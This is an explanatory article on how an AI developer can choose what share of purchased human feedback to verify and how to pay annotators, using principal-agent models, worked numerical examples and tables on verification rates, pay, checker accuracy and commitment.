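# How much human feedback to verify, and what to pay for it, when its accuracy varies

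## Why a developer has to check the human feedback it buys

Human feedback, in machine learning, means people's judgments of a model's outputs, which a developer uses to train the model. A person may say which of two answers is better, whether an answer is harmful, or whether a summary leaves something out. Developers buy these judgments in bulk, mostly from contractors, and the quality varies. Some come from careful reading and others from a glance, and the developer can't tell which from the judgment alone.

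A developer can protect itself by checking a share of the work, which costs money, and by making pay depend on the results. Economists have studied such arrangements since the 1970s as principal-agent problems, in which a principal pays an agent for work that the principal cannot fully observe. Here the principal is the developer, and the agent is the provider, the person who gives the feedback. Papers also call the provider an annotator, labeller, rater or worker. An item is one unit of feedback, such as one choice between two answers.

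### How human judgments train a model

The best-known use of human feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, the developer collects human preferences and uses them to train a second model, called a reward model, that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

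Each item of feedback is usually a comparison, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) makes this point and gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and this was the preferred answer.

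To turn such choices into scores, developers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the two answers have scores s₁ and s₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only gaps matter, since adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

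A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the separate reward model. The developer trains the language model directly on the same choices, raising the probability of each preferred answer and lowering that of each rejected one, relative to a frozen copy of the model. This saves a good deal of computing but does not improve the quality of the choices. With either method, the developer pools choices from many providers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) argues that pooling is already a rule for weighing people against each other, so it does not yield a neutral "human preference".

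### Where developers still buy human feedback

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert assigns it mainly to style and to preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers use automatic checks where a program can verify the result, mainly in mathematics, where it compares the final answer with the known one, and in coding, where it runs the code. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that rewards from these checks are cheaper and less subjective in such domains than written marking criteria. Developers also use AI models for some of the judging. Liu, Shi and Sun report that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarising and dialogue, though many systems keep some human supervision as a reference.

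*JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference judgments and rubrics (lists of criteria for marking an answer) as still the dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and Haupt (2026) assembled 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts and tried to predict them with executable programs, banks of rubrics, and models trained directly on the judgments. The programs and rubrics missed part of people's preferences in every domain, including those that developers usually treat as fully verifiable. This finding is about what people prefer, so it bears more on whether a proof is elegant than on whether it is correct.

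The market for human feedback is large. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Expert feedback is also expensive to check, because the person who checks a lawyer's judgment generally has to know the law too.

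### What hides the quality of one provider's work

A provider who reads both answers to the end and one who clicks after the first line send back the same kind of record: a prompt, two answers and a choice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a simple model of this in *How Humans Help LLMs*. On each item, the provider either works carefully and chooses as a random careful member of the population would, or effectively chooses at random. The commitment level, η, is the share of items the provider works on carefully. The model simplifies by using the same η for every item, although real attention probably drops on long or dull ones.

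Suppose that a fraction p of careful people would choose the first answer. The records will then show the first answer winning with probability

ηp + (1 − η)/2.

If p is 88% and providers treat 70% of items carefully, the first answer wins about 77% of the time. A reward model fitted to these records estimates a score gap of about 1.2, when the true gap is 2. The developer would see the same records if everyone worked carefully and 77% of people preferred the first answer, so it cannot tell carelessness from disagreement using only the pooled choices on that comparison.

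Disagreement about preferences is common and often legitimate. One person wants a short answer and another wants the reasoning, and neither is mistaken. In older labelling work, by contrast, such as marking which photographs contain a dog, an unusual answer is usually wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that a developer cannot be certain that a surprising preference is an error.

People also sometimes give answers without having a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they held no view, or made up a view on the spot. When they removed providers with highly inconsistent answers from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point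 scale. They take this as evidence that developers model noise as if it were human values. The flips alone show that the verdict depends heavily on whose answers the developer keeps, but not which verdict is closer to what people think.

Bad feedback does harm in large amounts, and Liu and colleagues cite noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets. But a developer can't reliably judge individual providers by the finished model's performance, which Liu and colleagues call an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for one person's effort. Before training, the developer mixes each provider's items with those of other providers, and often with AI-generated data. It then scores the trained model on dozens of measures. Someone who labels 1,000 items in a pool of a million supplies 0.1% of the data. If that person chose every label by coin toss, the benchmark scores would hardly change, and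 the developer couldn't use them to identify the person responsible.

### Checks, pay and the problems they address

The principal chooses a verification rate, v, which is the probability that it checks any given item of the provider's work. Each check costs the principal k. It also chooses a payment rule, which sets how much the provider earns for each possible result of a check.

Checking feedback and paying for accuracy are each weak without the other. Under flat pay, a check can correct the item being checked, but it gives the provider no reason to treat the next one differently unless the principal also dismisses people over bad results, which is a crude payment rule. And the principal can't base pay on accuracy until it checks some of the feedback.

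The checks have to be unpredictable, or providers could be careful only on the items they expect to be checked. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016), a theoretical paper, models a supervisor who picks workers at random and examines one task from each. If the supervisor examines m workers out of U, each worker faces a check with probability at least m/U. A higher probability gives the supervisor more influence over all the workers, including those who aren't checked. However, the number of items the supervisor has to examine grows in proportion to the number of items in the job.

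Checks and pay together address hidden effort, a problem economists call moral hazard. The principal cannot see how carefully a provider works. A homeowner who is out all day has this problem with a house painter. Sanding the old paint takes hours, but the wall looks the same without it until the new paint starts to peel two winters later. The homeowner can drop in unannounced and hold back part of the fee until those two winters have passed. Careful work on an item likewise takes the provider time and attention (the effort cost c), and with flat pay and no checks the provider gains nothing from it. Providers can become careless without acting in bad faith. Liu and colleagues expect tired people to drift into answers that save effort when nobody assesses their work.

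Hidden ability, or adverse selection, is the problem that providers know more about their own accuracy than the principal does. For example, a Portuguese tutor knows how well he speaks the language, but a parent who speaks none can tell only that he sounds fluent. Watching him work hard does not reveal his skill, and a generous fee attracts good and bad tutors alike. The usual remedy is screening, which means designing the terms so that whether providers accept, and which option they choose, depends on their accuracy.

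OpenAI faced the problem of hidden ability when it hired labellers for InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from 2022. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company compared applicants' judgments with those of its own researchers and treated agreement below 75% as grounds for a "soft" rejection. This test catches both people who cannot do the work and able people who honestly prefer other answers. That may have mattered little to OpenAI, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, but a developer who wants to learn what the public prefers would have to use the test more cautiously.

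Checking can also lead providers to report the quality of their data more honestly. *Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (2026) simulates a buyer of human labels for images whose sellers report their own data quality, measured as the effective number of independent human labels behind each image. Without verification, a seller profited most by overstating quality as far as possible, but verification moved the most profitable report much closer to the truth. The simulation looks at one seller at a time and assumes that the others report truthfully, which may not be the case in a real market.

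In practice, the problems are mixed together. Ten wrong verdicts on contract clauses may come from a good lawyer at the end of a long shift or from a diligent person who never studied law. Better incentives may help the lawyer, but money spent on them is wasted on someone who lacks the legal training.

### What "feedback accuracy" can mean

Reports that feedback has become more or less accurate can refer to different quantities. Accuracy with effort, aH, is the probability that an item is right when the provider works carefully, and accuracy without effort, aL, is the probability that it is right when the provider does not. The accuracy gap, Δ = aH − aL, is the amount that effort adds. Checker accuracy, r, is the probability that the principal's check of an item gives the right verdict.

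For preference items, the "right" answer could be defined as the choice that most careful people would make. A coin toss between two answers is then right 50% of the time on any item. If careful people split 90 to 10, aH is 90% and the gap is 40 points. If they split 60 to 40, aH is 60% and the gap is 10 points, even though the provider works just as hard.

A developer cannot separate these quantities by looking only at the share of items that pass its checks. In each of the invented cases below, 80% of items pass and aL is 50%.

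| Case | aH | Items treated carefully | r | True accuracy | Items that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful providers, hard items | 80% | all | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Able providers, patchy effort | 95% | two thirds | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Careful providers, faulty checks | 87.5% | all | 90% | 87.5% | 80% |

Stronger incentives could raise true accuracy to 95% where providers' effort is inconsistent. They would not help with providers who already do their best on hard items, where the principal needs more capable people or clearer questions. Where the checks are faulty, the feedback is better than it looks, and some providers who worked carefully would miss out on a bonus for passing.

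The three quantities also affect the provider's incentive differently. A provider with accuracy a passes a check with probability ra + (1 − r)(1 − a), because a faulty check sometimes passes a wrong item. Careful work therefore raises the chance of passing by (2r − 1)Δ. A rise in aH widens the gap Δ, so the same bonus gives the provider a stronger incentive to work carefully.

A rise in aL has the opposite effect. aL rises, for instance, when an AI assistant suggests an answer that the provider can simply accept. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows that, if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the payment needed to keep a provider attentive is inversely proportional to the assistant's error rate. Cutting that error rate from 10% to 1% would multiply the payment by ten.

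More accurate checks let the principal check less often. In the crowdsourcing model of *On Cost-Effective Incentive Mechanisms in Microtask Crowdsourcing* (2013), the lowest verification rate that still gets the best work from workers is inversely proportional to the reward and to 2r − 1, where r is the probability that a check is right. For the same reward, the rate must be about 11% higher than with perfect checks if checks are right 95% of the time, and 25% higher if they are right 90% of the time.

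A principal who knows only that feedback has become more accurate can't tell whether to check more or less of it. A rise in aL, the accuracy of careless work, makes care more expensive to buy but also reduces the damage careless work does. If aL rises far enough, the principal may do better to stop paying for care.

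## The basic trade-off between checking more and paying more

A principal can discourage a provider's carelessness in two ways. It can check more items, which makes it more likely to catch a careless mistake, or it can raise the pay that the provider loses when it catches one. Both cost money, and the model below calculates the cheapest combination. The model is a worked illustration that follows the economic literature on auditing, which grew out of research on crime, insurance and tax. It does not describe how any particular AI company sets its pay.

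For now, assume that checks are always right, that the provider cares only about average earnings, and that the principal announces a verification rate and keeps to it.

### What makes care worthwhile

The principal pays w for each item, unless it checks the item and finds a mistake, in which case it pays nothing. A careful provider makes a mistake with probability 1 − aH, and so expects to earn, after the cost of effort,

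w[1 − v(1 − aH)] − c.

A careless provider saves c but makes more mistakes, and expects w[1 − v(1 − aL)]. Subtracting one from the other shows that care pays when

v · w · Δ ≥ c.

Economists call this the incentive condition. Its left side is the product of the chance of a check, the pay at stake, and the amount by which effort improves the result.

Suppose careful work costs the provider 50 cents an item and raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. Then v times w must be at least $0.50 / 0.4 = $1.25. The principal could check every item and pay $1.25, check half and pay $2.50, or check a tenth and pay $12.50. Each offer is just enough to make careful work worthwhile for the provider.

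### The cheapest combination

The principal's expected cost per item is the cost of checking plus the pay it hands over:

kv + w[1 − v(1 − aH)].

It has no reason to offer more than the incentive condition requires, so it sets vw = c/Δ. The pay it expects to withhold from a careful provider is then c(1 − aH)/Δ, or 12.5 cents in the example, whatever the rate. That leaves only kv + c/(vΔ) to minimise. Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives k = c/(v²Δ), and therefore

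v* = √(c/(kΔ)) and w* = √(ck/Δ).

If a check costs $4, the best checking rate is about 56% and the best pay is about $2.24. The table compares this with other combinations that also keep the provider careful.

| Verification rate | Pay per item (w) | Expected pay | Cost of checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | $12.38 | $0.40 | $12.78 |
| 25% | $5.00 | $4.88 | $1.00 | $5.88 |
| 56% | $2.24 | $2.11 | $2.24 | $4.35 |
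| 80% | $1.56 | $1.44 | $3.20 | $4.64 |
| 100% | $1.25 | $1.13 | $4.00 | $5.13 |

The total cost is lowest when the principal spends as much on checking as it promises in pay. The total changes little near that point but rises steeply at low checking rates, so a principal unsure of its costs loses less by checking somewhat too much than by checking far too little. The best rate also changes slowly with prices because it depends on a square root. Quadrupling the cost of a check from $4 to $16 would only halve the rate, to 28%, and double the pay, to $4.47.

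The checking rate cannot exceed 100%, so when a check costs less than c/Δ, here $1.25, the principal checks every item and pays $1.25, and small changes in the cost of checking no longer affect pay. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, find the same in a different setting, where a customer gives an AI agent a share of the value of its output. If the customer verifies every round at a fixed cost, that cost affects whether the contract is worth offering but not the best share.

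The square-root rule assumes that checks only provide incentives. If the principal also corrects the mistakes it finds, each check of a careful provider's item saves it L(1 − aH) on average, so k in the formulas becomes k − L(1 − aH). With an error loss of $10, a $4 check effectively costs $3, so the best checking rate rises to about 65% and pay falls to about $1.94.

A principal should also ask whether to buy the feedback at all. In this example, a careful item costs $4.35, which is more than a check. If a check reveals the right answer, the principal would do better to have its checkers label everything, provided it has enough of them. Buying from providers becomes cheaper once a check costs more than about $4.75, or somewhat more after allowing for mistakes in unchecked items.

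### Providers who could earn more elsewhere

The incentive condition makes care better than carelessness, but a provider can also turn the work down. The participation condition requires that careful work on an item leave the provider at least as well off as the best alternative use of the time. If that alternative is worth u, then

w[1 − v(1 − aH)] − c ≥ u.

At the best rate and pay above, a careful provider expects to be paid $2.11 and puts in effort worth 50 cents, which leaves $1.61. A careless provider would also keep $1.61, because they expect less pay but put in no effort. The principal can't reduce this amount to zero without making carelessness more attractive, so providers whose alternative is worth less than $1.61 receive more than they need to accept the work.

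The principal could easily remove this surplus if it could charge providers an entry fee. Sreenivas and Larson also work out this case, in which the provider pays the fee up front, keeps the full value of the output, and so chooses the efficient amount of effort. Limited liability, the rule that the provider can't be made to pay the principal, excludes the fee.

Now suppose the provider could earn $3 elsewhere in the time an item takes. Expected pay has to cover the $3 and the 50 cents of effort. Adding the 12.5 cents the principal expects to withhold gives pay of about $3.63. With that much at stake on each item, the principal needs a verification rate of only 1.25/3.63, or about 34%. Its total cost rises from $4.35 to $4.88 because the extra pay exceeds the saving on checks.

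Well-paid providers therefore need fewer checks if everything else is equal, which it often isn't. A lawyer has better alternatives than a student, but careful legal work also takes more effort and checking it costs more. If every dollar amount in the example were ten times as large, the best rate would still be 34%. The principal can check less when pay is high relative to the cost of careful work.

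Fallah and Jordan (2023) study a richer version of the problem in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*. An agent chooses how hard to work and, separately, whether to follow a costly safety procedure. The principal pays the agent a share of the value produced and inspects at random for safety. When inspections become more expensive, the principal inspects less and pays more, as in the square-root rule. When the safety procedure becomes more expensive, pay rises again, but the inspection rate can move either way. In the simple model above, more expensive effort always raises the inspection rate until it reaches 100%. In Fallah and Jordan's model, pay also affects how hard the agent works on the main task, and unsafe work sometimes causes visible harm, in which case the agent loses its pay even without an inspection. A large enough increase in pay can therefore replace some inspections.

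Fallah and Jordan also consider a principal with a limited number of inspectors and many agents who differ only in how much they cost to inspect. The principal may concentrate on the agents who are cheapest to inspect and leave a substantial share of the others uninspected. They point out that agents could profit from this by making themselves harder to monitor. A feedback provider who writes long, tangled justifications could likewise become harder to check, whether or not they intended to.

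### Why very rare checks can look best

The balance between checking and pay depends on the payment rule. Suppose that the principal pays a bonus b only on items that it checks and finds correct. A careful provider expects v·b·aH and a careless one expects v·b·aL, so care pays when v·b·Δ ≥ c. This has the same form as before, but the expected cost of the bonus is now

v · b · aH = c · aH/Δ,

which does not depend on v. In the example it is about $1.13 an item. Halving the rate and doubling the bonus leaves the provider's expected earnings as they were and saves the principal half the cost of its checks.

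At a 10% checking rate, the bonus is $12.50 and the principal's total cost is about $1.53 per item. At 1%, the bonus is $125 and the total is $1.17. At 0.1%, the bonus is $1,250 and the total is $1.13. The cost keeps falling as the rate approaches zero, but at zero the incentive vanishes, so there is no best rate.

A higher w goes to every provider whose item is not checked, while a higher b goes only to providers whose items the principal has checked. Checking rarely is therefore expensive under the first payment rule and almost free under the second.

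The argument goes back to the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. If offenders respond only to the expected punishment, meaning the probability of conviction times the severity of the punishment, the state can halve the probability, double the severity and deter just as much crime while spending less on police and courts. Repeating this drives the probability towards zero and the punishment ever higher. Becker thought the saving might help explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders severely but convicted few of them.

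*Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) makes a similar point in finance. In one reading of the model, a firm knows how well its project has done, but an investor can find out only through a costly audit. Townsend first assumed that the firm's report determines whether an audit is certain or ruled out. He then showed that random audits can do better, because the threat of an audit is enough to keep the firm honest. Audits could even become arbitrarily rare if there were no limit on how severe the penalties could be.

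Recent work on contracts with AI providers runs into the same difficulty. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) model a customer who can't see whether a provider used an expensive language model or a cheap one. The customer gets a rough signal of quality and can pay for a better evaluation. They prove that if the customer can inspect at random and promise any payment, any contract that relies on costly inspections can be improved by inspecting less often and paying proportionally more. They note that nobody uses such contracts in practice.

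In *Contracts with Inspections*, Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024) allow the principal to withhold pay when an inspection catches the agent, but not to pay only when an inspection takes place. In their example, the best available work costs the agent 0.35 and yields 1 for the principal, while a shortcut costs 0.10 and succeeds half the time. Without inspections, the principal has to pay 0.50 to prevent the shortcut and keeps 0.50. If it always inspects, at a cost of 0.10, it can pay 0.35 and keep 0.55. Inspecting with probability 3/7 is enough to deter the shortcut at the same pay, and the principal then keeps about 0.61.

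When an inspection reveals what the agent did, an honest agent never loses pay. A check of feedback usually reveals only whether the answer is right, so a careful provider with 90% accuracy will sometimes lose pay for an honest mistake.

### What stops checks from becoming too rare

A cap on the bonus is the simplest obstacle. If the principal can't pay more than B on one item, the verification rate has to be at least c/(BΔ). In the example, a $50 cap would require a rate of 2.5%, so checking would cost 10 cents an item. This is still much cheaper than withholding pay, so a cap alone doesn't bring the rate back anywhere near 56%.

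Risk aversion is a stronger obstacle. With a 0.1% checking rate and a $1,250 bonus, a provider who carefully completes 1,000 items has a 41% chance of earning nothing. Most people who depend on the income would refuse, or would want much higher average pay to compensate for the risk. Guaranteed base pay would reduce the risk, but the principal would have to pay it on top of the bonuses. Higher checking rates are easier to accept. At 1%, the same provider would expect about nine bonuses of $125 and would almost certainly receive at least one.

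Risk aversion has the opposite effect when the large stake is a penalty. A risk-averse person fears a small chance of a ruinous fine more than its average cost would suggest, so Becker found the case for rare and severe punishment even stronger for such people. Limited liability prevents a principal from combining rare checks with large penalties for feedback. A principal that checks 0.1% of items would need a penalty of $1,250 for a mistake, and a provider paid a few dollars an item can't be made to pay that. The provider can lose at most the pay for the item, so the square-root rule applies again.

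Becker listed reasons why a state that can impose heavy fines might not set them as high as possible. Juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is too harsh, which makes each conviction more expensive. Society may also object to treating two offenders very differently only because of luck. Both concerns could arise with feedback. A checker who knows that marking one answer wrong will cost somebody a month's income may start to mark borderline answers as correct, and these are common on preference items.

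Offenders may also enjoy risk. Becker noted that judges widely believe the certainty of detection deters people more than the severity of punishment. In his theory, this implies that offenders prefer risk, in which case a moderate probability of conviction can be best. Feedback providers may respond to frequent checks for more ordinary reasons. For example, someone who has never experienced a 0.1% event may treat it as impossible.

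A promised bonus is especially hard to believe. The provider has to trust that the principal will carry out a $4 check that, nine times out of ten, will oblige the principal to pay $1,250. Skipping the check would save the principal over $1,100 on average, and the provider would probably never know. A threat to withhold pay is easier to believe because checks can save the principal money. One remedy from Saig and colleagues is to require that pay after an inspection never exceed pay without one, which guarantees that a best contract exists.

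### Keeping the promise to check

Even if it can withhold pay when it finds a mistake, the principal has a reason to break its promise to check. Suppose it has announced that it will check 56% of items, and providers have believed it and done every item carefully. Once the work is finished, finding a mistake saves the principal $22.24, which is the $2.24 in pay plus the $20 loss from the error. Only 10% of items contain a mistake, so a check saves $2.22 on average but costs $4, and the principal would rather not check.

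Providers who foresee this have no reason to be careful. But if they are all careless, half the items are wrong, a check saves about $11, and the principal wants to check everything. Providers would then go back to being careful, so neither universal care nor universal carelessness can last.

What can last is a mixture, which game theorists call a mixed equilibrium. Let s be the share of items that providers do carelessly. The share of wrong items is (1 − aH) + sΔ, and the principal is indifferent between checking and not checking when

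(w + L)[(1 − aH) + sΔ] = k.

Solving for s gives the share of careless work:

s = (k/(w + L) − (1 − aH))/Δ.

In the example, the error rate has to reach 18% before a check pays for itself, which happens when providers are careless on 20% of items. If the error loss is $10, they are careless on 57%. If the error loss is below about $5.76, checks are never worthwhile after the fact, so providers have no reason to take care on any item. If it is above about $37.76, checks pay for themselves even when everyone is careful, so the principal will check everything even without having promised to.

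The verification rate is still c/(wΔ), or 56%, because that is the rate at which providers are indifferent between careful and careless work. With pay held fixed, making careful work harder raises the verification rate but leaves the share of careless work unchanged. Cheaper checks reduce careless work without changing the verification rate. At $3 a check, for example, providers would be careless on only about 9% of items.

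Auditing theorists have long worried that a principal won't carry out the audits it promised. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) explains that once the principal has learned more from the agent's response to a contract, a costly audit is no longer in its interest. Random audits are especially hard to enforce, because an outsider can't easily tell whether the principal followed the announced probabilities. Buyers of feedback have an advantage over a tax office that sees each taxpayer once a year, because they deal in thousands of items. A provider who has submitted 1,000 items and received 560 check results can compare that share with the promised checking rate. The buyer could still report passes on items nobody checked, but a provider who knows that some of those answers were careless might notice.

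In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee (1989) finds that a government that can't bind itself to an audit policy can do as well as one able to commit fully if it hands the policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly observable totals. For a developer, the equivalent would be an outside quality team with its own incentive to carry out the checks. But the quality team's effort is hidden too. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that relies on an agent to do its monitoring, and finds that many monitoring policies, especially intensive ones, are unattainable even with unlimited funds to reward the agent.

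The contract can also remove the principal's temptation to skip checks. Fallah and Jordan describe an argument by Jost (1991) that under the best contract, the principal either inspects or pays the agent what the inspection would have cost. The principal then saves nothing by skipping a check. In the example, a provider would receive an extra $4 for each unchecked item, which is a lot to pay for a credible promise to check when basic pay is $2.24.

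### Checking selected results, and checking over time

So far, every item has had the same chance of being checked. The classic papers often let that chance depend on what the principal has already seen. In Townsend's model with non-random audits, the firm pays a fixed sum when its project does well and is audited only when it reports a poor result. This resembles an ordinary loan, where the lender investigates the borrower's accounts only after a default. Dye (1986), in *Optimal Monitoring Policies in Agencies*, found a similar pattern for hidden effort: in a variety of settings, the principal should investigate if and only if output falls below a critical level. Saig and colleagues note that Dye assumes agents dislike risk and payments have a limit, which prevents the principal from always gaining by making inspections rarer.

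Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png brought back random checks in their 1989 work on tax and insurance. They showed that, under very general conditions, the best policy audits some reports at random and rewards taxpayers whom an audit finds truthful. This combines elements of both payment rules above, since a check can benefit the person checked as well as hurt them.

The cost of inspection affects which results are worth inspecting. Saig and colleagues computed contracts for a coding benchmark, using a small set of tests as the first signal and a larger set as the inspection. When inspections cost little, the best contract had the customer inspect code that had passed all the initial tests. At higher costs, the customer instead inspected code that had failed them all, and at still higher costs, inspected nothing. In a separate question-answering exercise, the free first signal was response length.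 Under the best contract, the customer paid for human comparison only on short answers, and was 14% better off than under the best contract in which inspection did not depend on length. A developer might similarly use the time a provider spends on an item to decide whether to check it, although providers who learned of the rule could leave the page open while they did something else.

Checks can also vary over a working relationship. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study firms that benefit from a reputation for quality. An inspection gives a firm a reason to maintain quality and shows the principal the firm's current quality. They show that the best policy can be to sort firms into those recently inspected and those not, and inspect at random from the second group.

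Li and Libgober (2026), in *The Dynamics of Verification when Searching for Quality*, study checking without pay. A chief executive proposes acquisitions, wants one to go ahead whatever its quality, and loses the chance of any deal if the board catches a false claim. When checks are cheap and there is plenty of time, the board should check less and less often. This works because the board plans to accept any project at a deadline, so the executive has more to lose by being caught in a lie as the deadline approaches. If time is short and the board would rather have no deal than a bad one, the checking rate may have to rise.

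Paid feedback needs less checking when the provider has more to lose. If a failed check costs the provider both the pay for the item and future work worth F, the incentive condition becomes v(w + F)Δ ≥ c. If pay is $2.24 and the future work is worth $10, a verification rate of about 10% is enough, compared with 56% when only the pay is at stake. However, dismissal after a single mistake would be harsh. At the lower rate, a careful provider with 90% accuracy would have about a 64% chance of losing the job within 100 items, so the principal has good reason to wait for the results of several checks. In the last week of a project, the provider has little future work left to lose, so the principal would have to raise the verification rate back towards 56% or pay more.

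## How the best choice moves when accuracy changes

Under the square-root rule, the principal checks items at the rate v* = √(c/(kΔ)) and pays w* = √(ck/Δ) for each. Providers' accuracy with and without effort determines the gap Δ, and the accuracy of the checks determines how much of that gap the principal can observe. The example below again assumes that careful work costs the provider 50 cents an item, a check costs $4, and accuracy is 90% with effort and 50% without.

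### When careless work gets better

Suppose accuracy without effort rises from 50% to 70%, perhaps because providers can accept an AI assistant's suggestions. The gap between accuracy with and without effort then shrinks from 40 points to 20. The best verification rate rises from 56% to 79% and the best pay from $2.24 to $3.16, so an item done carefully costs the principal $6.07 instead of $4.35.

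Better feedback needs more checking because the provider has less to gain from care. A provider gains from care only by avoiding mistakes that would lose them pay. Out of 100 checked items, a careless provider used to get 50 wrong and a careful one 10, so care saved the pay on 40 items. Now it saves the pay on only 20 and takes just as much effort. The verification rate multiplied by pay therefore has to double, from $1.25 to $2.50. The cheapest way to double it is to raise both by about 41%.

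The checking rate reaches 100% when accuracy without effort is 77.5%, and pay is then $4. Above that accuracy, only pay can rise, and it rises faster than before, in inverse proportion to the gap between accuracy with and without effort. At 85%, pay is $10 and the principal's total cost is about $13.

Most of the extra money becomes profit for the provider. Careless providers now pass most of their checks, and a careful provider must earn at least as much as a careless one. After the cost of effort, the provider keeps $1.61 an item when careless work is 50% accurate, $2.41 at 70% and $8.50 at 85%. Mahzoon, Shourideh and Zetlin-Jones (2023), in *Indicator Choice in Pay-for-Performance*, give a simple version where effort costs c and always succeeds, carelessness succeeds with probability p, and the principal sees the result for free. The principal must pay at least c/(1 − p), which leaves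 the agent with pc/(1 − p) after the cost of effort. This equals the cost of effort when p is 50% and is nine times as much when p is 90%. According to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Bastani and Cachon call the version with AI help the human-AI contracting paradox.

Care also becomes more expensive as careless work gets more accurate if the principal pays a bonus only on items that pass a check. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) explains that when an agent has two possible actions, the best contract pays only for the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio, which here is the outcome that care makes more likely by the largest factor. For feedback, that outcome is a passed check. Care makes a pass 1.8 times as likely when careless work is 50% accurate, but only 1.06 times as likely when it is 85% accurate. The expected bonus per item rises from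 $1.13 to $9.

When providers have good alternatives, a change in the accuracy of careless feedback affects the verification rate more than pay. If a provider could earn $3 elsewhere in the time an item takes, a rise in that accuracy from 50% to 70% increases pay only from $3.63 to $3.75, but the verification rate has to rise from 34% to 67%.

A principal cannot always replace checks by waiting for careless work to cause visible harm. Fallah and Jordan show when this fails for an agent who can skip a safety step. Suppose the agent receives a share of the output and loses it if harm occurs. Taking the step then protects at most the output's full value multiplied by the chance that skipping it causes harm. If the output is worth $100 and the step costs $5, skipping it must cause harm at least 5% of the time, or no share will persuade the agent to take it. As careless work improves, visible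 failures become rarer, so a developer who relies on them gradually loses influence over providers.

### When careful work gets better

Clearer instructions or better training might raise accuracy with effort from 90% to 95%. If the principal uses checks only to set pay, the wider gap between accuracy with and without effort makes both checks and pay more effective. The best checking rate falls from 56% to 53%, and the best pay falls from $2.24 to $2.11.

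However, if the principal also corrects the mistakes it finds, the net cost of a check, k − (1 − aH)L, replaces k. As long as this is positive, the rule becomes

v* = √(c / ([k − (1 − aH)L]Δ)) and w* = √(c[k − (1 − aH)L] / Δ).

With an error loss of $10, a $4 check saves an average of $1 when careful work is 90% accurate and 50 cents when it is 95% accurate, so the net cost of a check rises from $3 to $3.50. The higher net cost and the wider gap together lower the verification rate from 65% to 56%.

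Pay could move either way, because the wider gap lowers it and the higher net cost of checks raises it. Differentiating the net cost divided by Δ with respect to aH gives

[L(1 − aL) − k] / Δ².

Pay therefore rises if L(1 − aL) is greater than k, and falls if it is smaller. L(1 − aL) is the average saving from checking a careless item, so pay rises when corrections alone would cover the cost of checking careless work. In the example, this saving is $5 and a check costs $4, so pay rises from $1.94 to $1.97. With an error loss of $5, the saving would be $2.50 and pay would fall from $2.09 to $2.04.

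The five-point improvement reduces the principal's total cost, including the loss from uncorrected mistakes, from $4.75 to $4.39 an item. The principal should be willing to pay up to 36 cents an item for training that achieves it, provided careful work doesn't become more tiring.

When errors are very expensive, greater accuracy can make it best to check only some of the work instead of all of it. With an error loss of $40 and 90% accuracy, checking corrects enough errors to cover its whole cost, so the principal checks everything and needs to pay only $1.25. At 95% accuracy, each check has a net cost of $2, so the best checking rate falls to 75% and pay rises to $1.49.

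### When the checks are wrong

Checkers make mistakes too. If a checker's accuracy is r, the principal sees a gap of only (2r − 1)Δ between careful and careless providers. When checks only set pay, (2r − 1)Δ replaces Δ in the original formulas. At r = 80%, a careful provider passes 74% of checks and a careless one passes 50%, so the 40-point gap in their accuracy shows up as 24 points. The best verification rate rises from 56% to 72%, and pay rises from $2.24 to $2.89.

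| Checker accuracy | Verification rate | Pay per item | Correct items that lose pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56% | $2.24 | 0% |
| 95% | 59% | $2.36 | 3% |
| 90% | 63% | $2.50 | 6% |
| 80% | 72% | $2.89 | 14% |
| 70% | 88% | $3.54 | 27% |

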